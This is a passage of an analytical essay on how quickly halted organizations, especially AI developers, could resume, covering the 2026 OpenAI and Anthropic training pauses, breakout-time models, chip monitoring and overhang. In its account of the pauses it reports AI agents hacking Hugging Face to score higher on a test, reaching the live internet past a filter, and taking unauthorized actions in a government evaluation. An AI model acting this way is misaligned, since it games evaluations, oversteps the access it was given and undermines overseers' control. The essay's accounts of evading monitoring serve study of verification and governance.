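| It never revoked the credentials, and the manager ignores the committee and skips the trial | 6 hours |

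Canceling the compute contract makes no difference by itself, because the company could sign another and load the software before the committee finished deliberating. The contract matters only if the weights are also gone, because the company would then need machines to retrain. Deleting the weights has by far the largest effect, but it has no effect if the company can download a good enough substitute. An inspector who scored each asset separately and added up the scores would miss how the effect of removing one asset depends on which others are available.

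These figures assume that the company may load software and retrain models before the committee approves. If the committee forbade that, the basic case would still take seven days, but a restart that required retraining would take about 96 days.

Unlike the other inputs, the five-day approval delays a restart only if the manager waits for it. Revoked credentials would also delay a disobedient manager, provided the security staff refused to issue new ones. If the old credentials still work, nothing physical prevents a restart the same day. The company therefore needs two estimates, one for a restart that follows the rules and one for a restart that breaks them. The board can plan around seven days if it trusts the manager, but should plan around six hours if it has doubts about the manager or the agents.

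Those six hours are also all the time there is to respond. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behavior by an agent. If a critical security boundary is at stake, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity. With monitoring that fast, the insurance company would take one hour to notice and decide, leaving five to act. A monthly inspection would be too slow here, though it might be adequate for a chemical plant that needs two years to rebuild.

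### A file in place of months of training

The department's model took 90 days to train. If its weights fill two terabytes (two trillion bytes), copying them over a connection that carries ten billion bits a second takes about 27 minutes. The hour in the table includes time to check the copy.

Trained weights store work already done, as enriched uranium does, and a partly trained model is like partly enriched uranium. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If a developer stops a 90-day run on day 60 and has a checkpoint from that day, it needs 30 more days to finish, or 60 with half the chips. If it deletes every checkpoint, it needs 90 days with all its chips and 180 with half. As with Iran's centrifuges and uranium, removing the stored work can add more delay than removing much of the equipment.

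Removing a model is harder to verify than removing uranium. Inspectors can weigh the uranium left after some has gone into a bomb, but running or copying a model uses nothing up, and one forgotten copy on an old disk makes deleting all the others pointless. Confirming deletion is therefore as hard as confirming that a weapons archive has been destroyed.

The 90 days in the example cover only the final training run. If the company deleted its code and notes along with the weights, it might need months more to repeat the research behind that run.

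### Staff who do not forget

People were the scarcest part of American readiness to test nuclear weapons, but AI agents do not retire or forget. The weights that give an agent its abilities do not change after ten years on a disk. They include skill that nobody has written down, so copying the file passes on something like tacit knowledge. An organization can also keep the agents' working records, such as their instructions, notes on unfinished tasks and logs of past decisions. With the weights and the records, it can put 300 agents back to work where they stopped.

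The records matter more than their size suggests. An insurance company that kept the weights but deleted the records would have capable agents with no information about its open claims, unusual customers or the previous year's mistakes. The agents would have to relearn the job, though probably faster than new human staff.

A long halt still makes restarting somewhat harder, because passwords expire, suppliers alter the software that the agents connect to, and laws and prices change. After two years the agents would resume exactly where they left off, with information two years out of date. If a department rented its model from another company and the supplier had withdrawn that model, a newer one might respond differently to the same instructions.

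Most AI developers still depend on people as well. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If human and agent output simply added up, such a developer could lose half its researchers during a halt and still keep about seven-eighths of its output. The loss would presumably be larger, since somebody has to choose the agents' projects and judge the results. Even so, resignations during a long halt would do much less harm to such a developer than to a weapons laboratory.

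### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped and restarted major training in 2026. OpenAI's first pause came after a swarm of its agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

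OpenAI's statement of August 18 described several halts that ended at different times, so no single figure captures how long the company took to restart. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. That pause was over by August 18, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many workloads involving Astra, an unreleased model with unusually strong hacking skills, were also on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

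OpenAI evidently kept what it needed to resume. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk under the company's own safety rules, and within days it was releasing the model. OpenAI itself also decided when each workload could resume. Fortune (2026) noted in August that OpenAI's rules had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, so the company was applying a rule that it had written and could change.

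The second pause began after a gap in a network filter let an agent in a training run reach a public chatbot on the live internet on September 20. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and "subsequently" paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause did not cover work on less capable models. OpenAI again controlled the restart, and it promised to resume "only when we are confident" of additional safeguards, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

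Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Condon placed the decision to pause the rest of training around September 25, and if that is right, the wider pause lasted about six days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the company's announcement of the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. Anyone who relied on that announcement would have had no time to respond before training resumed.

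Anthropic disclosed its first pause around the start of September. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for "several weeks" after two incidents that became known in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a British government cybersecurity test. The pause covered only some of Anthropic's training, and the company chose when to end it. Anthropic had outside evaluators review the incidents, tightened access to its systems and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Without a start or end date, outsiders can calculate little from this case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

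On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend; *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and existing models stayed on sale. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic itself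 will decide when to start pretraining, and it will wait longer if its progress on safety by January is unsatisfactory.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell the delay from an ordinary gap between projects. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter answered that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Outsiders have little way to check the company's statements about the delay against what its chips are doing.

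| Pause | Length | What the restart waited for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks for most of the reinforcement learning, longer for the largest run | Secure systems, wider monitoring and evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | 11 days at most | Proof that the network gap was closed, and more security tests |
| Anthropic, summer | "Several weeks" | No published condition |
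| Anthropic, pretraining | At least six weeks | Better security for the weights, and better alignment |

These lengths are closer to upper limits on resumption time, because the companies spent the pauses on repairs and tests that they wanted to finish before deciding to restart. OpenAI's September restart cannot have taken more than 11 days, and a company willing to leave the gap open might have done it in hours. This resembles the claims department, where the machines are ready long before anyone has permission to use them. OpenAI also changed its frontier training slightly when it resumed, running it without access to the live internet.

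### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of progress

How much a pause sets a developer back is a separate question. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that Anthropic's pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

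Nearly all of the six weeks disappears because the rest of the research goes on. A simplified calculation, which is not the project's own model, shows how:

*Progress lost = length of the halt × share of progress that depends on the halted work*

A company that stopped all research for 42 days would lose 42 days of progress. A loss of two to three days is about 5 to 7 percent of that, which is plausible if the delayed model would have sped up later research only slightly during those six weeks. Meanwhile, researchers can test new methods on smaller models and use what they learn when the large run begins.

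Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. This wait can slow progress more than the much longer pretraining delay, which happens only once, because it applies to every new model and keeps the best one out of the research that builds the next.

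Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", arguing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over a rival, and between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over a Chinese developer. Amodei conceded that smaller-scale research would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, as Rojas reports. This may be compatible with a model in which all but two or three days of the delay vanish, because the two claims may concern different dates. The next Claude model could come out most of six weeks late while dangerous capabilities, which would arrive later, were hardly delayed. Competitors and customers would care about the release date, while someone worried about catastrophe would care about when dangerous capabilities arrive.

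Amodei's case is helped by faster progress, because each week of stoppage then loses more of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, a complete stop of six weeks would lose as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have a year earlier. But METR's researchers thought that much of the speedup came from the help of AI itself, and Anthropic did not stop using its existing models. Amodei had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a full stop or pause in AI development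 "infeasible and undesirable". He was defending a slowdown, and the AI Futures Project did find one, though it was smaller.

Moving staff may slow Anthropic more than the pretraining delay does. The company is transferring more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. The estimate of two to three days covers only the pretraining delay, not any progress lost through these transfers. The transfers would do much less to lengthen a restart, because these people still work for Anthropic, their skills are fresh, and a manager could send them back within days.

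A halt can set an organization back by much more or much less time than it needs to resume. If the claims department stayed shut for a year, it could still restart in seven days, but it would have missed a year of claims. Anthropic presumably has the code, chips and people to begin the postponed run soon after deciding to, even if the delay had set it back six full weeks. A government that wanted the pause to give safety research more time would need to know how much progress the company had lost. If it feared that the company might end the pause without warning, it would need to know the resumption time, for which there is no public estimate.

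## When the capacity to resume grows during the halt

Restarting usually gets harder the longer a halt lasts. North Korea's unfinished reactors decayed beyond saving, and veterans of American nuclear testing retired. For a halted AI industry, restarting could get easier. If suppliers keep delivering chips and researchers keep improving their methods, the time needed to finish the halted work shrinks every month, even though everyone obeys the order.

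Suppose a developer needs 90 days to train a model and agrees not to start. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that compute doubles every six months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing work needed for a given capability to a third each year. If both trends continued, and training sped up in proportion, the 90 days would shrink as follows:

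| Length of the halt | With more chips | With more chips and better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 90 days |
| One year | 22 days | 7.5 days |
| Two years | 6 days | 15 hours |

Real training would speed up less than the table shows, because very large numbers of chips are hard to use efficiently, and the last column applies only if somebody keeps improving the algorithms. Growth matters much less during a short halt. At this rate, compute would grow by about 17 percent in six weeks, the length of the delay Anthropic announced in November 2026.

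### A pause between two rivals

Gan, of Texas A&M University, wanted to know how long two rival countries could sustain a pause while their compute grew. The setting comes from Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause the most advanced AI development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. In Gan's version, the leading country has just built AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research, and the follower is six months behind. Both stop trying to make more capable models but continue safety research and keep adding chips.

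Gan then calculates how long the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader if the follower secretly resumed work. This catch-up time is a resumption time that ends when the follower reaches the leader's present capability.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it picks up from work the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed:

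*Catch-up time = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a)*

Here *G* is the initial capability gap, *a* is how much of the gap the follower's own research closes each month, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *ln* is the natural logarithm.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the follower's own research adds 1 arbitrary point of capability a month and diffusion at first adds 3.9, for a total of 4.9. A follower six months behind at that speed has a gap of 29.4 points, and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of it a month.

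*Catch-up time = (1 ÷ 0.133) × ln(1 + 3.9) = about 12 months*

The follower starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up because there is less and less left to copy. By the time it has closed half the gap, diffusion adds only about 2 points a month. Gan chose the inputs to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped.

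More compute makes the follower's own research faster. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. If *a* in the example rises from 1 to 2, catch-up time falls to about 8.2 months. If *a* rises to 4, it falls to about 5.1 months. Gan's full model also accounts for the chips added during the catch-up and for how better AI helps research. It gives a catch-up time of 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The gap in capability is the same on all three dates, so an inspector who compared only the two countries' AI models would see no change.

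### Less time to notice and respond

The leader keeps its lead only if it can answer a secret restart in time:

*Time to detect + time to respond < catch-up time*

The scheduled end of the pause also protects the leader if it comes before the follower can catch up. Otherwise, a fixed deadline for detecting cheating eventually becomes too long. A promise to detect cheating within ten months looks adequate when catching up takes 12 months, the margin negotiators wanted for Iran. But a year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader after 8.61 months, before the ten-month deadline.

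Faster detection costs more, and Gan asks when the two countries would stop being willing to pay for it. The model gives each country these values for four outcomes, in arbitrary units:

- 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time
- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats

When inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race. A cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a 32 percent chance of getting caught in time is enough to remove the temptation. This security is weak, because at that detection rate a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

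In the model, monitoring finds evidence of cheating at random times, at an average rate that depends on how much the countries spend. With a 12-month response window, inspectors need an average of one finding every 31 months to have that 32 percent chance of finding evidence in time. With a 5.74-month window, they need one every 15 months, which costs about twice as much. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 units it gains from pausing instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, that buys enough monitoring only while the response window is at least 6.89 months.

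| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years, but catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even though nobody has cheated.

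The agreement also depends on both countries keeping the capacity they have promised not to use, because the threat of a rival restarting deters each from cheating. If the leader needed a month to restart, cooperation would last only until month 14.8. The threat must also be credible. In Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario, an all-out race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Cooperation becomes possible at month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and ends at month 10.4.

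### How much depends on the inputs

Month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and on strategic control, and the price of monitoring is also an assumption. The six-month lead and the year to catch up are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Changing one input at a time moves the last date on which cooperation is possible:

| Change | Last month of cooperation |
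|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |
| A secret restart by the leader also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

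The most doubtful assumption may be that a follower gains a decisive advantage by passing a paused leader. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out a 36-month pause, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first after it restarts. If all that matters is reaching that stage first, the follower gains little by cheating.

The finding that catch-up time shrinks is much more reliable than the date. In the model, catch-up time shrinks whenever the follower can do some research of its own and its compute keeps growing. If neither country added chips, catch-up time would stay constant at somewhat more than 12 months. Algorithmic progress during the pause would also shorten it, but the model counts only compute growth.

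### Proposals to lengthen breakout time

Researchers had borrowed the term breakout time for AI before Gan's paper. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as the time an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited AI activity. The agenda's open questions include how long China or North Korea would take to make an advanced AI chip, how long a state would take to build a hidden data center, and how long breakout time needs to be. It suggests dismantling the chip supply chain as one way to lengthen breakout time.

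Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, wrote a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its aim is to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. The draft has three main controls:

- **Training:** It bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
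- **Chips:** Governments locate existing chips and track new ones. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.
- **Research:** Governments prohibit work on better algorithms for general AI, and on anything that would undermine the monitoring. They check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills.

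Like the limit on Iran's enriched uranium, the cap on training prevents anyone from storing up work that would shorten a later breakout. But the cap will remain effective only with the ban on research. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that limiting computing power alone will not pause AI development, since better data and algorithms would still improve the models. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then in a little over four years a training run too small to need approval could match a run done today at the upper limit. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computing work.

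Moving chips to monitored sites does little by itself to slow a restart. A government that expelled the inspectors would keep the chips, just as North Korea kept its reactor. But the move does give earlier warning and make a shutdown easier. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point.

Removing the chips would add far more time. Scher and colleagues say that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to preserve safe uses of current AI, and they are optimistic that monitoring and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. Gan's model suggests that removing everyone's chips also has a drawback if the only answer to cheating is to restart, because it slows the response as well as the breakout.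 That matters less if other governments would respond with sanctions or force, since a decade's warning would give them ample time.

A proposal that circulated before a US-Chinese summit planned for September 2026 goes further than the draft treaty and copies the design of the Iran deal. It would limit AI capability so that even a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. Such estimates are very uncertain, so the margin is wide enough that the true figure should still be at least a year. Regulators could allow stronger models if they allowed fewer chips, or the reverse, and they would tighten the limits if a better algorithm leaked. The author thought AI able to improve itself without human help was only one to two years away, so the plan would require developers to delete the weights of their strongest models, including GPT-6.

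Deleting a halted organization's models would remove stored work, much as shipping out its uranium did for Iran, but the organization could still start from the best models that anyone can download. The larger difficulty is that nobody has a unit for measuring the distance between today's AI and a dangerous model, whereas analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time because they knew how much separative work a bomb required. Each improvement in AI can also speed up the next.

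### Hidden chips and smaller training runs

Governments have a good chance of controlling new chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could track what these firms make or, in the worst case, stop production. Stopping production would also stop the growth in compute that drives Gan's result.

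Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but its survey of large data centers located sites holding only 15 percent of the total. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A thorough search by governments would find more, since Epoch relied mainly on public sources and looked only for large sites.

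Satellites can reliably find a data center that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, conclude that a pause looks enforceable as long as dangerous training needs more chips than that, and that deliberate concealment could raise this threshold. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is about 600 times smaller, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and tracking chips from the factory. Better algorithms would make satellites less useful over time. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need only 10,000 in a little over two years.

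An organization that cheats might not need one large site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that developers are learning to spread training across many data centers, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. They favor tracking chips over searching for buildings. They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can send out text but not the much larger flow of data that joint training requires. Most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of development, although giving inspectors physical access could partly make up for methods that aren't ready.

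Limits on training also come too late if a dangerous model already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that governments would then have to control how people run the model, and perhaps how they modify it after training. Running or modifying a model can take far less compute than training it, so governments would have to monitor many more chips.

### Whether a pause stores up a jump

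Some people who worry about AI oppose a pause because of overhang, the possibility that unused capacity builds up during a halt and causes a sudden jump afterward. Jeffrey Heninger described the concern in 2023 in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* If governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train models with far more compute than before as soon as the ban ended. Safety researchers would have less time to study each new generation of models, and society less time to adapt. Heninger wrote that if this were certain to happen, it might be better not to pause.

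Heninger looked for overhang in other technologies that depend on one important input, as vehicles depend on engines, and his summary of the result was "No." A later comment in the discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, apparently also by Heninger, concedes that land speed records showed a partial and short-lived overhang. The US Navy between the world wars may have shown something like it, but the other great powers' navies did not. This is some evidence that overhang is uncommon, but it is weaker evidence about AI because AI systems, unlike cars, could help design their successors.

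Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, accepts that progress would speed up after a pause but finds that a pause can still reduce the total risk. Gan divides the risk into two parts. One builds up each month that an AI model of a given capability is in use. The other comes from each advance to a stronger model, and depends on how far capability advances but not on how fast. Without a pause, the scenario takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, another judgment by the AI Futures Project.

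Gan then assumes that safety research achieves nothing, which should be the hardest case for a pause. Risk is measured as cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. A 12-month pause at the start changes it as follows:

*Added while waiting: 0.028*

*Saved afterward: 0.201*

*Net change: 0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173*

The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70 percent. Waiting adds little risk because the first model is not very dangerous, and the overhang lowers risk because a developer with more compute spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because by then the model in use during the wait is too dangerous. Slowing down throughout, by limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, delays the finish by the same 12 months but raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points,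 because the developer spends longer at every level.

Whether the 4.72 points are real depends mainly on the assumption about speed. Gan cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's objection that racing to catch up after a pause could add risk if danger rises more than in proportion to speed. That seems plausible, since testers have less time to notice a problem in one model when the next model arrives in weeks. The AI Futures Project has warned that if an international agreement leaves chips idle, AI could advance extremely fast once the agreement ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

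A pause works far better in the model if safety research works. At the rate of progress Gan assumes, a developer that pauses for the first year, moves its research compute to safety and then resumes at the old pace cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The extra chips also help. After a year, the developer has four times the compute, so it can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the others for safety research.

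Overhang would therefore cause a jump only if developers used the extra compute to move faster. A single company could decide not to, but rivals released from a pause on the same day would have strong reasons to race. Finke warns that a fixed end date also gives developers time to prepare for a surge, and envisions raising the limit on training in steps instead of lifting it all at once.

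## Should preserved capacity count against the completeness of a halt?

An organization can stop everything its principal told it to stop and still be days away from starting again. It is tempting to call such a halt incomplete, and the argument for doing so has four steps:

1. A principal orders a halt to prevent a future course of action, as well as to end today's activity.
2. Preserved capacity shortens the way back to that course.
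3. A halt that preserves capacity therefore achieves less of what the principal ordered.
4. Completeness measures how much of the order the organization has carried out, so such a halt is less complete.

The argument reflects the worry of the owner whose chemical was poisoning the river. But it applies only to some orders and some assets, and it relies on equating an order with the reason for giving it.

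### From a shorter way back to an incomplete halt

Some orders are pauses for inspection. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 to close a gap in its network, and always meant to resume. If a plant owner stops production so that an engineer can inspect a boiler, a manager who sells the boiler has not obeyed more completely than one who keeps it, because the owner never asked for the sale and probably did not want it.

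Even very long halts can be pauses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues might hold back superintelligent AI for decades, but they intend the halt to end. Many agreements are vague about when they end. Finke surveyed major arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Most deal only with a country that wants to leave early. When an order to halt is equally vague, nobody can tell from its wording whether the principal would want the machines kept in working order.

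Preserved capacity also does not always make resumption faster. Canceling the insurance claims department's compute contract, for example, added nothing to its resumption time. An asset matters only if it affects the step that determines how long resumption takes and the organization could not easily replace it. Many assets also have other uses, such as the skills of chemical plant operators, who can clean up a plant as well as run one.

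How quickly an organization could resume is also different from how likely it is to try. Suppose an organization that keeps its capacity could restart in 30 days and has a 5 percent chance of trying. If it were stripped of all that capacity, it would need 300 days, but its leaders would feel cheated and the chance of an attempt would be 20 percent. If outsiders need 60 days to respond, stripping is better, because they would stop every attempt by the stripped organization and none by the intact one. If they need 400 days, they would be too late either way, and stripping would raise the risk from 5 percent to 20. The Arms Control Association feared that the June 2025 bombing would have a similar effect.

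The biggest problem is the phrase "achieves less of what the principal ordered". A manager who has shut down every line has fully carried out an order to stop production, even if the principal also hoped for lasting protection, because that hope was not part of the order. A car waiting at a red light with its engine running has stopped just as fully as a car up on blocks, although its stop is easier to reverse.

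Combining the two facts in one score loses information that the principal needs. Suppose two factories each have ten machines and each receives an order to stop. One scraps six and keeps running the other four. The other switches off all ten and scraps two. If an inspector averages the share of activity stopped and the share of machines scrapped:

*First factory: (60% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 60%*

*Second factory: (100% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 60%*

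The two factories have equal scores, but only the first is disobeying. Its owner should find out why four machines are still running. The owner of the second has to decide whether eight idle machines are a danger and, if so, give another order.

Preserved capacity counts against the completeness of a halt when the order covers that capacity. The 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to remove centrifuges as well as limit enrichment, so any surplus centrifuge left in place would have been a shortfall. President de Klerk ordered South Africa's bombs dismantled, so a bomb left intact in a vault would have made that halt incomplete even if nobody ever touched it. A principal who wants the capacity gone can say so in the order. If the order only requires production to stop, the principal cannot fairly mark the organization down later for still owning a factory.

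### What it costs to demand destruction

If a principal can have everything destroyed just by ordering it, a cautious one might do so every time. That has drawbacks, some of them for the principal.

Destroying capacity can also destroy evidence. South Africa's destruction of its records made a restart harder, but it also made the government's account harder to check. Bombing is a cruder way of doing the same. The Arms Control Association wrote after the 2025 strikes that the IAEA would probably never be able to establish a reliable baseline for Iran's uranium and centrifuges, which would make it hard for inspectors to verify the limits in a new deal. Similarly, if an AI developer deleted a model after it misbehaved, nobody could study the model to find out why.

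A halt can also lose the people who would make it safe to resume. Under Finke's scheme for AI, governments would raise the limits on training as safety research advanced, including research on alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Many of the people best able to do this research now build the models. Anthropic filled more than 100 of its new safety and security roles by transferring staff from work such as training. If an order to halt had closed the company, those people might have left for other industries, which would have delayed the research needed to end the halt and made it last longer. Little direct evidence exists on how large this loss would be, because no government has closed a leading AI developer.

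Some halts are mistakes. A regulator may close a plant because of a faulty test, or a board may stop a product that turns out to be harmless. An organization that kept its staff and machines loses a few weeks of output, but one that got rid of them has to build a new plant, just as the power companies would have had to build new reactors if they had promptly dismantled the old ones. Destroying capacity is safest when nobody will have a good reason to resume the activity, and a principal is rarely certain of that when giving the order.

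The last drawback of demanding destruction is that it gives the organization a reason to hide assets, since every asset it declares will count against it. Iran had warned in May 2025 that it would take steps to protect its nuclear material if anyone attacked, and on June 16, three days after the first Israeli strikes, it told the IAEA that it was taking "special measures". The Arms Control Association thought this suggested that Iran had a plan ready for moving its enriched uranium. Bombing is an extreme case, but a milder demand creates the same incentive. For example, a company told to delete all copies of its software can avoid losing it by hiding one.

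### Why an easy promise is a weak one

The obvious reply is that an organization with its capacity intact has given up nothing, because it has only promised to stay stopped and can break that promise whenever resuming becomes attractive.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave this reply its best-known form in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which studies tactics whose essence is "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Most of the essay is about how negotiators can win by visibly making themselves unable to retreat, which leaves the other side to give way. But it also deals with promises, which people need whenever an agreement leaves one of them an incentive to cheat. Schelling points out that a company's "right" to be sued is valuable for this reason. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract.

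Sometimes no such promise is available. Schelling's example is two countries that want to agree not to make military use of an island. If neither can trust the other's word, they "may have to destroy the usefulness of the island itself". The example illustrates the case for dismantlement well, because once the island's harbor is wrecked, neither country has to guess what the other will want in ten years.

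Schelling also gives a reason for an order to restrict capacity. A threat of punishment works only if both sides can see when someone has broken the rule, so the threat may have to apply to carrying weapons instead of using them. Similarly, a principal who could not detect a secret restart might forbid the organization to own the machines, which are easier to see. The ban on machines is then a practical substitute for the ban on production, and an organization that keeps the machines commits a real breach even if it never runs them.

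The same essay shows that an organization can sometimes make a believable promise without destroying anything. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. If the house is worth that much because it is near the buyer's business, the buyer could make the limit true by moving the business away, but would be no better off. The buyer does better by betting a third party $5,000 that the price will not go above $16,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would then cost $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to the buyer, so the seller has to believe the limit.

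A halted organization could do something similar by leaving money with an outsider and losing it if it restarts without permission. Suppose a restart would earn the organization $5 million, whether or not anyone caught it, and it has deposited $8 million. The deposit is a sufficient deterrent if:

*Chance of detection × $8 million > $5 million*

So the chance of detection has to be above 62.5 percent. If inspectors would catch only half of all restarts, the deposit has to exceed $10 million. Schelling notes that such arrangements have a weakness, because the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and the third party might agree. A deposit has the same weakness if its holder can be persuaded. It also won't deter an organization that values the restart more than any sum it could deposit, such as a government that thinks it needs a bomb to survive.

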